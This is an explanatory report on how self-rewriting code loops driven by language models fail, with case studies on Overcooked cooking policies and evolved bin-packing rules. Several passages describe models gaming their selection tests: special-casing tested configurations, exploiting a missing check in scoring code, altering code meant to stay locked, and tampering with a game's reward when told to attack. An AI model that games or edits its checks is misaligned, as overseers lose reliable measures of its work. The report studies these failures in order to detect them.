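# Reward hacking, brittle heuristics and silent regressions in systems that rewrite their own code

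## How programs that rewrite themselves choose which change to keep

Some AI systems improve software by trial and error. A language model or another search procedure proposes a change to a program's code, an automatic test scores the changed program, and the system keeps the change if the score has risen. Researchers have used this method on cloud schedulers, mathematical constructions, and programs that run on graphics chips or play video games. These systems are usually called "self-improving", which is a little misleading because most of them improve only the program, not the language model that writes the changes.

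A program that rewrites itself chooses which changes to keep using a test that only approximates what people want, so it can score well without doing what they want. It may exploit a loophole in the test, or work well only under the few conditions tested. It may also lose an ability that nobody thought to measure. Distinguishing these failures requires knowing fairly exactly how the system accepts a change.

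### The update loop

An *update loop* repeatedly changes code automatically, scores the result, and keeps or discards it. The version the system currently keeps is the *incumbent*. In each round, the system gives a language model the incumbent's code, a description of the task and the results of the previous run. The model writes a modified version, the *candidate*. The system runs the candidate under a fixed set of test conditions and reduces the outcome to one number, the *selection score*. It then applies an *acceptance rule*. If the candidate meets the rule's condition, it becomes the new incumbent; otherwise, the system reverts to the code it had. The loop stops when the budget runs out or the score reaches a target.

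*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) gives the simplest version of the rule. The score L(θ) of a version θ is the share of n fixed tasks that it gets right, and a candidate θ′ replaces the incumbent θ when L(θ′) > L(θ). Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a candidate solves eight that the incumbent failed and fails five that the incumbent solved. Its score rises by three points, so the rule accepts it, including its five new failures. The loop has already run both versions on the same tasks, so it has the data to detect these failures. Yin and colleagues point out that subtracting one version's result from the other's gives +1, 0 or −1 for each task, which shows which tasks got worse.

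Small differences in the acceptance rule affect which changes survive. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a candidate that only ties the best score so far. This lets the search move between candidates with equal scores, but it also lets in harmful changes that don't affect the score. Requiring a higher score rules out ties, but when scores vary from run to run, a candidate can still win by luck. *InterEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves reward programs for humanoid robots, therefore replaces the best program only when the gain exceeds the run-to-run noise. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) requires a rewritten recommender to beat its parent by a fixed margin before replacing it. It also uses separate groups of users for trying out edits and for deciding which version to keep, since repeated comparisons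 on one group can inflate the scores there.

Some selection rules check more than the score. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three open-source frameworks. ShinkaEvolve builds only on correct programs. GEPA runs the full validation only after a change improves results on a small batch of cases. OpenEvolve has no separate correctness gate, so the user's scoring code has to catch wrong answers.

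Many of the larger systems keep a population of programs instead of a single current version. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern. The system picks parents from a database, usually favouring high scores, asks a language model to modify one parent or combine several, scores the offspring and adds them to the database. Acceptance then becomes a matter of degree, because programs with higher scores tend to get more descendants. Mistakes also do more harm, because one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns. The system in that paper has a second agent read each candidate that passes the test, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

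### What the loop may change

The developers decide which parts of a system the loop may rewrite. Zhang and colleagues let it rewrite a tree of if/else rules that predicts what a partner in a cooking game will do and picks an action to match. FunSearch, an early system of this kind, rewrote a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

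The program may also be part of an AI agent. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into the weights of its language model, which are the numbers set in training, and a *scaffold* of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changing the scaffold leaves the weights fixed and is typically faster and easier to reverse than changing the model. An agent that edits its own control code is running an update loop on its scaffold.

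The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) writes a few lines of code that alter one block of its own weights, and the system then compares the new version with the old on the same tasks and random seeds. *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes coding agents that edit policies (rules for choosing actions), configuration, memory and tests. If those tests also supply the score used to choose which change to keep, editing them may be the easiest way for an agent to raise the score.

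### The score and the objective

Developers care about the *true objective*, meaning how well the program does its job across everything people will use it for. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat this as a quantity that may be impossible to compute, since a full evaluation could need unlimited testing. An acceptance rule, however, has to finish and return yes or no. The selection score measures only the part of the true objective that fits in the test. A *held-out test* measures some of the rest, under conditions that the loop neither runs nor gets feedback from. It matters most under *distribution shift*, when people use the code in conditions that differ from those in which the loop selected it.

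Take a program that finds routes through buildings. The old rule scores 6 on every floor plan. A language model proposes a new rule that scores 9 on the three plans in the test and 2 on any other. The loop compares 9 with 6 and accepts. If a share q of real use takes place on unseen plans, the new rule's average is

9(1 − q) + 2q = 9 − 7q,

which falls below 6 once q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. At q = 0.2 the average is 7.6, so the update is an improvement overall, even though people in unfamiliar buildings have lost two thirds of the performance they had. At q = 0.5 it is 5.5, and the loop has made the program worse while recording a gain of three points. The loop's data do not contain q, so more careful measurement of the 9 and the 6 would not help. A held-out test on a fourth plan would expose the drop to 2 at once, though deciding whether to reject the update would still take an estimate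 of q.

### Three failures that overlap

The scores alone don't show why the new rule does badly elsewhere. It might contain stored answers for the three tested plans, or it might follow the left-hand wall, which happens to work in those three buildings. Both versions score 9 and 2. The second would be a *brittle heuristic*, a rule of thumb that works in the tested conditions and fails when they change modestly. The common names for failures overlap because they describe different aspects of a change: how the score rose, where the gain holds, and whether anything got worse unnoticed.

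*Reward hacking* means raising the selection score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a clear case from a search for programs that decide which entries a language model should keep in its working memory, within a fixed budget. The scoring code never checked that the number of entries kept matched the budget, and the search found a program that did nothing and benefited from the missing check. Such a loophole does not depend on which inputs the test contains, so reward hacking need not be overfitting.

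*Overfitting* means fitting the particular conditions tested, so that performance is worse under other conditions. A change can overfit without exploiting a loophole or making the program worse than before. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had language models speed up programs for graphics chips and then tested the winners on held-out settings. On one cryptographic task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a version that ran 6.87 times as fast as the starting code on evenly spread data, a genuine gain, but only 1.02 times as fast on skewed data.

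A *silent regression* is a loss of performance, correctness or safety that the tests in use do not detect. Moser and colleagues construct one in which the tested tasks are exactly the tasks that matter. In a four-task version, the starting program solves every task but exceeds the time limit on each, so its selection score is 0 and its true score is 4. The first update makes one answer fast enough and breaks another, which raises the selection score to 1 and lowers the true score to 3. The second update does the same, and both scores become 2. The acceptance rule approves both updates, although the program can now solve only two of the four tasks. This mathematical construction does not show how often such chains of updates occur, but it proves that they can occur without an adversary. Retesting occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

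A single change can show all three failures. On another of Gallego's tasks, every tested configuration shared one setting, and the model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for it. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on that setting and 0.90 times as fast on the held-out setting. The specification required general code, but the fast path raised the score without making the program faster in general. The gain did not carry over, and the loop did not measure the setting where the program had become slower.

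Definitions of reward hacking differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is wider than the one above. It says reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy, or stand-in, leads to poor performance on the true reward. That would cover the time-limit example and many overfitted programs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and that optimising it leave the true reward lower than under that policy. A trick that leaves the true reward unchanged therefore does not count. The narrower definition above is useful in practice because it separates an exploited loophole, which calls for a repaired test, from a genuine improvement that generalises badly, which calls for a broader one.

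Losses can also appear long after a system accepts a change, when conditions shift. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) had coding agents write programs for five kinds of task, along with checks meant to flag trouble while the programs ran. The researchers then altered the environments and counted a failure whenever a program lost more than half its score. The checks written by OpenAI's agent Codex missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest and 89% in AppWorld, a suite of simulated applications, but caught all eight in the survival game Craftax. The loop had kept versions only for performing the task better, so nothing in it rewarded good checks. When the researchers told Codex, the strongest agent, that it would be called back only if a check flagged trouble, its misses on new Seaquest programs fell from 69% to 6%. Three open models still missed 84% to 100%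 across Seaquest and AppWorld.

### What a branch in the code can do

These failures can enter code through a single line that separates tested cases from all others, such as "if the configuration is this one, do A; otherwise, do B." Improving A raises the score, while neglecting B affects nothing the loop measures. Code that behaves differently when it recognises the tested configuration is called *fingerprinting*, and it can arise without any intention to cheat. Gallego did not instruct the models to game the test. The programs could read the configuration because the testing software passed it to them as ordinary parameters, and the feedback covered only the tested settings.

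A branch is harmless if someone maintains both sides of it. Suppose the route-finding program used the new rule on the three known plans and the old rule on all others. It would score 9 on the known plans and 6 on the rest. Its average would be 9 − 3q, where q is the share of plans that are not among the three, so it would never drop below 6.

Moser and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which a candidate runs the acceptance test on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the test accepts it and the right answer if the test rejects it. The test is therefore wrong either way. As long as programs can do this, no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. A time limit on each candidate prevents this, because a candidate that runs the whole test inside itself exceeds the limit. It does not prevent the gradual loss in the four-task example, which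 happens beyond the limit.

An advantage of explicit code is that people can read it, compare two versions line by line, and restore the old one. In Gallego's experiments, a plain text search for branches on configuration values flagged every winner that gamed the test through such a branch, before any held-out run. But reading the code can still miss regressions. Another program in the same experiments had no new branch, yet it ran 2.10 times as fast as the original in the tested mode and 0.34 times as fast in the held-out mode. The model had rewritten a shared subroutine in a way that overloaded the chip's fast storage when the held-out mode called for many more copies of the subroutine.

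Evolved programs are also harder to understand when there is more code to review. Cheng and colleagues readily understood the evolved solutions in all ten of their case studies, but those were short pieces of core logic. When Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and researchers a run containing 50 program versions, the participants reported being overwhelmed by the information and unable to tell what strategies the programs used.

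Restoring an old version depends on somebody noticing that the new one is bad. In the memory-management project, the search at iteration 1264 produced a program whose score came from a change to code that was supposed to stay locked. The researchers noticed this, discarded the program and went back to the one from iteration 1073.

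## Code-written players in the cooking game Overcooked

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that researchers use to test whether a program can cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then fill a dish with it and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the cooks have no individual scores. They cannot talk, and each can hold only one item at a time.

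A loop that improves a cooking program has to try each version out with somebody, so the partner becomes one of the test conditions. The program can then overfit its partner, much as a route-finding program can overfit the floor plans in its test. It can also overfit the kitchen. Most studies use five standard layouts:

- *Cramped Room* has one pot and little space, and the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way.
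- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a shorter walk to different things, which rewards splitting the work.
- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop where the cooks need to walk in compatible directions.
- *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop where good teams leave onions and dishes on counters for each other.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks completely. One can reach the onions and dishes, the other the pots and the serving counter, so every soup depends on passing things across.

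### Why a good cook can fail with a new partner

Micah Carroll and colleagues released Overcooked-AI in 2019, along with several players trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from reward. Some of these had trained in *self-play*, with a copy of themselves as the partner. People can cook with them on a web page, and *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fail. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, they struggle once the human has left plates on several counters. Some stand in a corner, and others keep putting down and picking up the same onion, although they can carry out every step of making the next soup.

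To measure the problem, Gessler and colleagues trained ten players separately in self-play, using the same method but different random seeds, and then paired players from different runs. The last column of the table shows a remedy they tried afterwards.

| Kitchen | Score with own copy | Score with a player from another run | Same, after training from varied starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
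| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two kitchens the change of partner hardly matters. In Counter Circuit it costs almost two thirds of the score.

Players from different runs might have settled on habits that clash, such as which way to walk round the loop. Or they might play in much the same way, but with small differences in timing and movement that put a partner in situations it has never met. To find out which, the researchers let players from different runs cook together, saved every tenth moment of those games, and started further self-play from the saved moments. Each player saw a wider range of mid-game situations but had no chance to learn the habits of players from other runs, because it never trained with them.

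That removed most of the loss in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations. I am a little more cautious about this conclusion for the two loop-shaped kitchens, where players still scored 71 and 44 points less with a stranger than with their own copy.

 Clashing habits may explain part of what remains.

These players are neural networks, but a program made of if/else rules faces the same risk. A situation that never came up in its trials still triggers some branch, and nobody has checked what that branch does.

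### How Co-π-tree writes and keeps a policy

Co-π-tree, a system for playing Overcooked by Zhang and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to write a policy as ordinary code.

1. The model writes a *partner-prediction tree*, a set of if/else rules that guesses which of six actions the partner is carrying out: picking up an onion, putting it in a pot, picking up a dish, filling it, delivering the soup, or putting something on a counter.
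2. It writes an *action tree*, which chooses the cook's own action from the same six and can take the guess into account.
3. A further call to the model translates both trees into one Python function. The function receives a short description of the kitchen, including what each cook is holding, whether a soup is ready and whether any pot has room. It receives no positions, because a separate fixed program does the walking.
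4. The system runs the function in the game with one *source partner* and records the team's score and a log of what happened.
5. The new policy becomes the incumbent if its score at least ties with the best so far.
6. The model reads the incumbent's log, picks the one branch that seems to waste the most time, and proposes a change to it for the next round.

If several rounds pass without a gain, the system raises the language model's sampling temperature, which makes the model's proposals more varied. The system stops after ten rounds, and the finished policy runs without a language model.

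The loop worked well in one example from Cramped Room. Under the first policy, an empty-handed cook fetched a dish as soon as a soup was ready, even when a pot still needed onions. Under the revised policy, the cook fetched a dish only when no pot had room. Together with two other changes, this raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7, which is more than one extra soup per game.

One of those other changes contains a mistake. When a cook is holding a dish and no soup is ready, it tells the cook to put the dish down if a pot is cooking and to pick up an onion if all pots are idle. But a cook holding a dish cannot pick up an onion, and the instructions to the model explicitly forbid proposing this. The Python version may have fixed the mistake, since the translation step may add a helper that replaces illegal actions. Without such a fix, whenever the partner took the only soup first, the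 cook would be stuck until the partner had filled the pot alone. With a hard-working partner, this would barely lower the score.

The acceptance rule compares only two team totals, both earned with the same partner. These totals don't show which cook did the work, which branches of the code ran, or how the policy would score with another partner. As with losses on untested floor plans, the rule would miss the harm if a new way of handing over items gained 20 points with the source partner but lost 40 with a cook who uses a different counter, and it would accept the change.

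### What refinement gained, and where it gained nothing

The final evaluation did use other partners. Zhang and colleagues had a pool of six, five trained by different kinds of reinforcement learning and one that imitates recorded human play. In each kitchen, they built a policy with each of the six in turn as source partner and tested it with the other five, in both roles, for five games per pairing. The test partners had no influence on which changes the loop kept, so this was a held-out test.

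Co-π-tree had the highest average score of nine methods in eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and role. Its reported lead of 35.4% is over the average of the other methods, which include some weak players. The lead over the strongest competitor, CausalPlan, which calls a language model during the game, is about 6%, with averages of about 154 and 144 points. Co-π-tree has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 97.1% less time per decision than the two methods that call a language model during the game.

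The policy was also tested without refinement to find out what the loop contributed. The table gives average scores in the two roles.

| Kitchen | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 163.1 / 161.5 | 182.3 / 180.1 |
| Coordination Ring | 153.8 / 148.3 | 165.9 / 162.1 |
| Counter Circuit | 104.0 / 100.7 | 117.8 / 116.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260.3 / 226.6 | 274.6 / 239.1 |
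| Forced Coordination | 66.8 / 35.8 | 62.7 / 35.6 |

In four kitchens, refining the player with one partner raised its scores by 12 to 19 points when it played with partners the loop had never used. This is good evidence that most of what the loop learned in those kitchens was about cooking rather than one partner's quirks.

Forced Coordination is the exception. The unrefined policy scored slightly higher in both roles, but the standard deviations lie between 22 and 31, so there is no reliable difference. Even if each average covered 150 independent games (six source partners, five test partners and five games each), the larger gap of 4.1 points would be only about 1.2 standard errors. Refinement therefore brought no measurable gain, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it did harm. The policy still had room to improve, since one of the reinforcement-learning players averaged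 61.3 in the role where the policy scored 35.6, though with a wide spread.

The paper's explanation is that the code fits the source partner's handoff habits, such as when to leave an onion or a dish on the counter. With a partner who has different habits, the same branch still produces legal actions, but they score less. This would be a brittle heuristic that is hard to spot, because nothing crashes and every move looks sensible.

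Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not rule out another, which is that the loop found nothing useful in this kitchen. The paper notes that progress during refinement can be flatter here because so much depends on the partner doing its share. Overfitting should have raised the code's score with the source partner but not with the others, whereas a failed search should not have moved either score much. The paper does not compare the two scores.

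The human trials give another reason to care about the choice of test partner. Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 18 to 30 from a local university, nearly all new to the game, and gave each at least five practice rounds. They then played two games with each method, one in each role. The full Co-π-tree had the highest average in all five kitchens, though not every difference was statistically significant. The methods it beat included a simpler version in which the model still wrote a prediction tree but the action tree did not use its output. With the artificial partners, this simpler version had outscored the full one in six of the ten combinations of kitchen and role, for example by 282.7 to 274.6 in Asymmetric Advantages.

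So a developer who chose between the two designs by their scores with artificial partners would often have picked the one that did worse with people. The paper suggests that predictions help less when a partner's actions are hard to interpret. The volunteers did not play with the unrefined policy, so it is unclear how much of the gain from refinement carries over to humans.

### Moving a policy to another kitchen

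Zhang and colleagues also took policies written for one kitchen and ran them unchanged in another. They report the result as *transfer retention*. If R(s→t) is the average reward in kitchen t of a policy learned in kitchen s, then

retention(s, t) = R(s→t) / R(t→t) × 100%.

A value of 100% means that the imported policy does as well as one learned in the new kitchen. For several pairs of kitchens, the value was close to or above 100%, with no further calls to the language model. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy had captured general skills, such as preparing ingredients and delivering soup, rather than just memorised a layout. The input size of a neural network trained in self-play depends on the map, so it could run only between some kitchens, and it transferred poorly even between those. ProAgent, which consults a language model throughout the game, kept the largest share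 of its performance.

Co-π-tree succeeds partly because its rules contain no positions or directions. A fixed walking program finds the way in each new kitchen, so moving from Cramped Room to Coordination Ring changes less for the rules than for a network that takes in the whole map. This design is sensible, but it means that the transfer test measures skill at ordering the cooking steps more than skill at moving around an unfamiliar kitchen.

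Transfer to the Forced Coordination kitchen was weak. The paper points to the need to pass objects across and rely on a partner for the other half of each job. The set-up probably contributed too. The model's instructions for this kitchen alone restrict the cook's actions and add counts of the onions, dishes and free spaces on the counters. Code written for another kitchen was unlikely to use those counts.

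Retention also has to be interpreted with care because it depends on how good the local policy is. A value above 100% can mean that the imported policy is excellent or that the local one is poor. The same loss in points is also a larger percentage of a low score. One soup fewer per game would take about 7% off a local score of 274.6, the average in one role of Asymmetric Advantages, but 32% off the 62.7 in Forced Coordination.

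### Conflicting priorities and a pool of opponents

Code-written players can also fail when they haven't been selected by score. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested language models in games that continue while the model is thinking. In their version of Overcooked, a scripted partner delivers onions to a randomly chosen pot or counter. One agent used DeepSeek-R1 to write Python code that then chose the moves.

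The code checked too little of the kitchen. The cook stood still when it was holding an onion and all the pots were full, although it could have put the onion down, fetched a plate and served a soup. Different programs for the same game also had conflicting priorities. One put a held onion into an empty pot before doing anything else, while another served finished soup first. When the cook had an onion in hand and a soup was waiting, it went back and forth between the two jobs. Either order might have worked if the cook had followed it consistently.

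When the model had plenty of time to think, its code scored 0.58 in Overcooked on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 when the same model planned the moves directly. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the code scored 0.94 and direct planning scored 0.96. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Freeway can be solved with a standard search algorithm, which a model can easily write, while Overcooked requires inferring a partner's intentions from their past actions, which is much harder to put into a few rules.

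If Co-π-tree's problem is that it learns from a single partner, an obvious remedy is to use several. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar in a competitive game where two players each control a ball and try to push the other's out of a ring. A language model writes a program and revises it after each set of matches. The program joins a pool of earlier winners only once it wins 60% of its matches against opponents from that pool. After 20 rounds, the newer programs had higher ratings, and the final one won all its recorded matches against a random player and three programs written by language models with simpler prompts.

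Testing against a pool makes it harder for a program to win by exploiting one opponent's habit. But apart from a random player at the start, every program in this pool came out of the same loop, so they could all share a weakness that none of them exploits. The pool may also provide less variety than its size suggests. The published formula makes the chance of drawing an opponent proportional to e raised to the power of its Elo rating, a measure of strength borrowed from chess. New programs start at about 1,200, and on that scale a program rated ten points above another is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. Unless the software rescales the ratings, a candidate would nearly always face the current leader.

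Lv and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work. In Overcooked, the equivalent would be to accept a change only if it raises the average score across several partners, or only if it does not lower the score with any of them. Either rule would work with the six players in Co-π-tree's pool, but would require more games per round and leave fewer unfamiliar partners for the final test.

### One score for opposite faults

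Even with more partners, a single team score often fails to show what went wrong. A team can fail to deliver a soup because both cooks fetched dishes and nobody loaded the pot, or because both loaded onions and nobody fetched a dish. These faults lower the score by the same amount but need opposite corrections.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) calls this *feedback aliasing* and studies it in a game called Cleanup, where ten players share a river and an orchard. A player gains a point for picking an apple and loses one for cleaning the river, but apples grow back only if the river is clean enough. A language model writes one program that controls all ten players, then revises it three times based on its results.

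The total reward rises with the number of cleaners up to a point and then falls. If it were 40 − (n − 4)² with n cleaners, for example, two cleaners and six cleaners would both give 36, so the total alone would not be enough for a model to decide whether to add or remove cleaners. Other measurements can separate the two cases. The apples run out early when there are too few cleaners, and the rewards become very unequal when there are too many, because the cleaners give up reward while the others eat.

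Gallego gave the model either the average reward alone or the reward together with measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, and in both cases told it to maximise reward per player. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised efficiency (the group's total reward per time step) from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extra measures made almost no difference in Gathering, a simpler apple-picking game in which the model can already tell from the reward how to improve.

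The code is also consistent with this explanation. With the extra measures, the models wrote schedules that sent more players to clean when the river was dirtier, whereas with the reward alone they fixed the number of cleaners in advance. However, each condition had only three runs, and the conditions' ranges overlap. The experiment also changed both the amount and the kind of information the models received, so it supports this explanation but does not rule out others.

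Co-π-tree partly addresses this by giving the model a log of the game along with the score. The log can show that both cooks were fetching dishes, which helps the model propose a better change. But whether a change is accepted still depends only on the total score.

Gallego found no evidence of reward hacking in these experiments. In a separate test, a model explicitly instructed to attack the system found ways to raise the reward by tampering with the game. This shows that such tampering was possible, but the test did not measure how often a model would do it unprompted.

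In a later experiment, described in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the process around the model that writes the players, including its prompts, feedback and helper functions. The agent kept a change if it raised the score on a set of random seeds. The paper calls these seeds held-out, but this report counts them as part of the selection score because they were used to choose which changes to keep. The agent tried 93 changes and kept 47.

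When the target was efficiency in Cleanup, average efficiency with Gemini rose by two thirds, from 1.93 to 3.20. But the average return of the worst-off player fell from −159 to −211, as that player lost more so that the others could have apples. When the target was instead the return of the worst-off player, the agent had the players take turns at cleaning. That return rose to 290 and efficiency was still 3.16, so the unfairness had added almost nothing to efficiency, at least with this model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, efficiency was lower when the target was the worst-off player's return, at 2.57 instead of 3.12.

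Gallego inspected the final code from all 12 runs and found no gaming there either. However, the agent was not allowed to change the part of the system that checked the programs, a restriction meant to prevent reward hacking. The finding therefore applies to a set-up in which one of the easiest ways to cheat was already blocked.

### Newer models and unseen levels

Five kitchens are too few to show how well code-written players cope with new levels in general. Three papers from the autumn of 2026 tested this in other settings, with newer models or on a larger scale. They vary the level or the rules of the game, but don't test how the players cope with unfamiliar partners.

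The most encouraging results come from *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents wrote programs for 28 simulated tasks, most of them about moving objects with a robot. The researchers then froze each program and ran it on 100 new arrangements of the objects, after checking that the agents had not practised on them. On the 16 tasks that came with a hand-built planner, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a 95% success rate, compared with 47% for the planners. Success rates varied much more on some of the hardest tasks. On one that involves sweeping objects into a drawer, five programs by the same model ranged from 15% to 100%.

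Programs can generalise well beyond the examples used to write them, but Merler and colleagues drew the new arrangements from the same distribution as the old ones, so their test involves no distribution shift.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write programs to play Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, and then altered the game's physics in eight ways. The three best programs all survived to the end of the test in four of the altered games, including one with stronger gravity and one with narrower gaps. Adjusting the numbers in the code without changing its logic fixed some of the failures, but not those under reversed gravity, which requires different logic.

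The same paper shows why a loop needs to keep its best version. In six Atari games, 72% of the trial games scored below the run's best score so far. Ahmed and colleagues always revised the latest program but stored the best one separately, so a bad revision wasted time but did not lose the best program.

In November, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reported a much sharper failure. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for four tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple maze-like worlds where the player sees a window of seven by seven squares. The programs succeeded every time. When the researchers changed the window to five by five squares, or to the whole map, the success rate fell to between 0% and 11%. Enlarging the view did as much damage as shrinking it because the code was written for a particular input format. The model then revised each program once, without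 any trial runs, and the success rate returned to between 98% and 100%.

Revising a program without testing the new version could also make it worse. In a simulated StarCraft battle of eight soldiers against nine, the original program still won 97.67% of its games when the soldiers could see further. The model revised it anyway, and the win rate fell to 71.33%. Running both versions against the same opponents before replacing the original would have exposed the drop.

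## Bin-packing rules evolved by language models

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers, or *bins*, as possible, when every bin has the same capacity. In the *online* version, items arrive one at a time, and a program has to place each one before it sees the next. Companies face this problem when they cut parts from standard lengths of material or assign jobs to computers. It is easier to analyse than Overcooked because it has no partner or map. Only the bin capacity and the sizes, number and order of the items can change from one test to another.

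Two simple rules from the 1970s are still the usual baselines. *First fit* puts an item into the earliest-opened bin with room for it, while *best fit* puts it into the fullest bin with room. If the first bin has 30 units left, the second has 12, and the next item takes up 10, first fit uses the first bin and best fit uses the second. Both rules open a new bin only when no open bin has room, and neither contains a number that depends on the item sizes.

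### A score for every bin

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) introduced FunSearch, which treats a packing rule as a scoring function. The function takes the size of the new item and the remaining space in every bin that can hold it, and returns a score for each bin. A fixed program then puts the item into the bin with the highest score. The search started from best fit, which scores each bin as the negative of the *gap*, the space left over once the item is in.

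Özcan and Parkes (2011) had already used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates, to find a table of scores for the same problem. FunSearch had a language model write the scoring function as code. Each prompt showed the model two earlier programs in order of score and asked for a better one. Programs were selected using a score based on the number of bins they used on a set of training instances. The system kept ten separate populations and regularly replaced the worst half with copies of good programs from the rest. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

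The researchers ran the search on two kinds of data. In one, the bins hold 150 units and the item sizes are whole numbers spread evenly between 20 and 100. In the other, the bins hold 100 units and the sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve, with an average of about 40. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound on the number needed.

| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
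|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 120 items | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| Even spread, 1,000 items | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

These were held-out tests, and the result was repeatable. Ten separate searches on Weibull data each produced a rule that beat best fit. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the researchers excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because a rule selected on 5,000 items had to work on 10,000. This guarded against one kind of overfitting, but each rule's test items came from the same size distribution as its training items, and the bins had the same capacity.

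Evolution of Heuristics, a system published in 2024, uses a language model to evolve a plain-language description of each rule alongside its code. It needed far less computation than FunSearch, and its rule beat FunSearch's on four of six Weibull test sets and tied on another. The test sets varied in bin capacity and number of items, but each contained only five instances, and all drew item sizes from the same distribution.

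### Ten rules on 6,064 instances

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested these rules on a much wider range of problems. They took five evolved rules:

- FS1 and FS2, which FunSearch selected on evenly spread sizes
- FSW, which FunSearch selected on Weibull sizes
- EoH, the rule from Evolution of Heuristics, also selected on Weibull sizes
- EoC, from a version of the same system that evolves code without descriptions

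The researchers compared the evolved rules with first fit, best fit and three other hand-designed rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Many of the instances came from research on the offline problem, where the program sees all items in advance, so the researchers shuffled the items.

On new Weibull data with 5,000 items, FSW again did very well, with 0.69% excess bins against 4.14% for best fit. On the full set of benchmarks, its excess was 113.21% against 5.85% for best fit, and it was the worst of the ten rules on every dataset in the set.

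The paper is inconsistent about how it combined the datasets. A figure caption calls the totals sums over all datasets, but the conclusion treats 113.21 and 5.85 as averages. They can't be sums, because best fit's excess on one dataset alone was 9.6% and the excess on any dataset is at least zero. It is less clear whether the average weights each dataset or each instance equally, which could matter because 3,840 of the instances come from a single dataset.

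The conclusion also says that FSW's excess was almost 20 times that of best fit, which is correct but easy to misread. With a lower bound of 1,000 bins, FSW's excess of 113.21% means about 2,132 bins, and best fit's 5.85% means about 1,059. FSW therefore used roughly twice as many bins as best fit, which is still a very poor result.

The published code makes it possible to work out how a rule can fail this badly. For an item of size s and a bin with b units left, FSW first computes

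f(b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where c is the largest remaining space in any bin, normally that of an empty one. If no bin is an exact fit, every bin after the first in the list gets the score f(previous bin) − f(this bin). Suppose that the capacity is 100 and every item has size 10. Then f is 110 for an empty bin, 99.1 for a bin with one item and 110.4 for a bin with two.

If a bin holds one item and the bin before it holds two, it scores 110.4 − 99.1 = 11.3 and gets the next item. Once it also holds two items, the empty bin after it scores 110.4 − 110 = 0.4, while all others score zero or less. FSW therefore opens a new bin after every second item. It would need 500 bins for 1,000 items, while first fit or best fit would need 100. Only about 1% of items in the Weibull data are this small, so the search did not penalise this behaviour.

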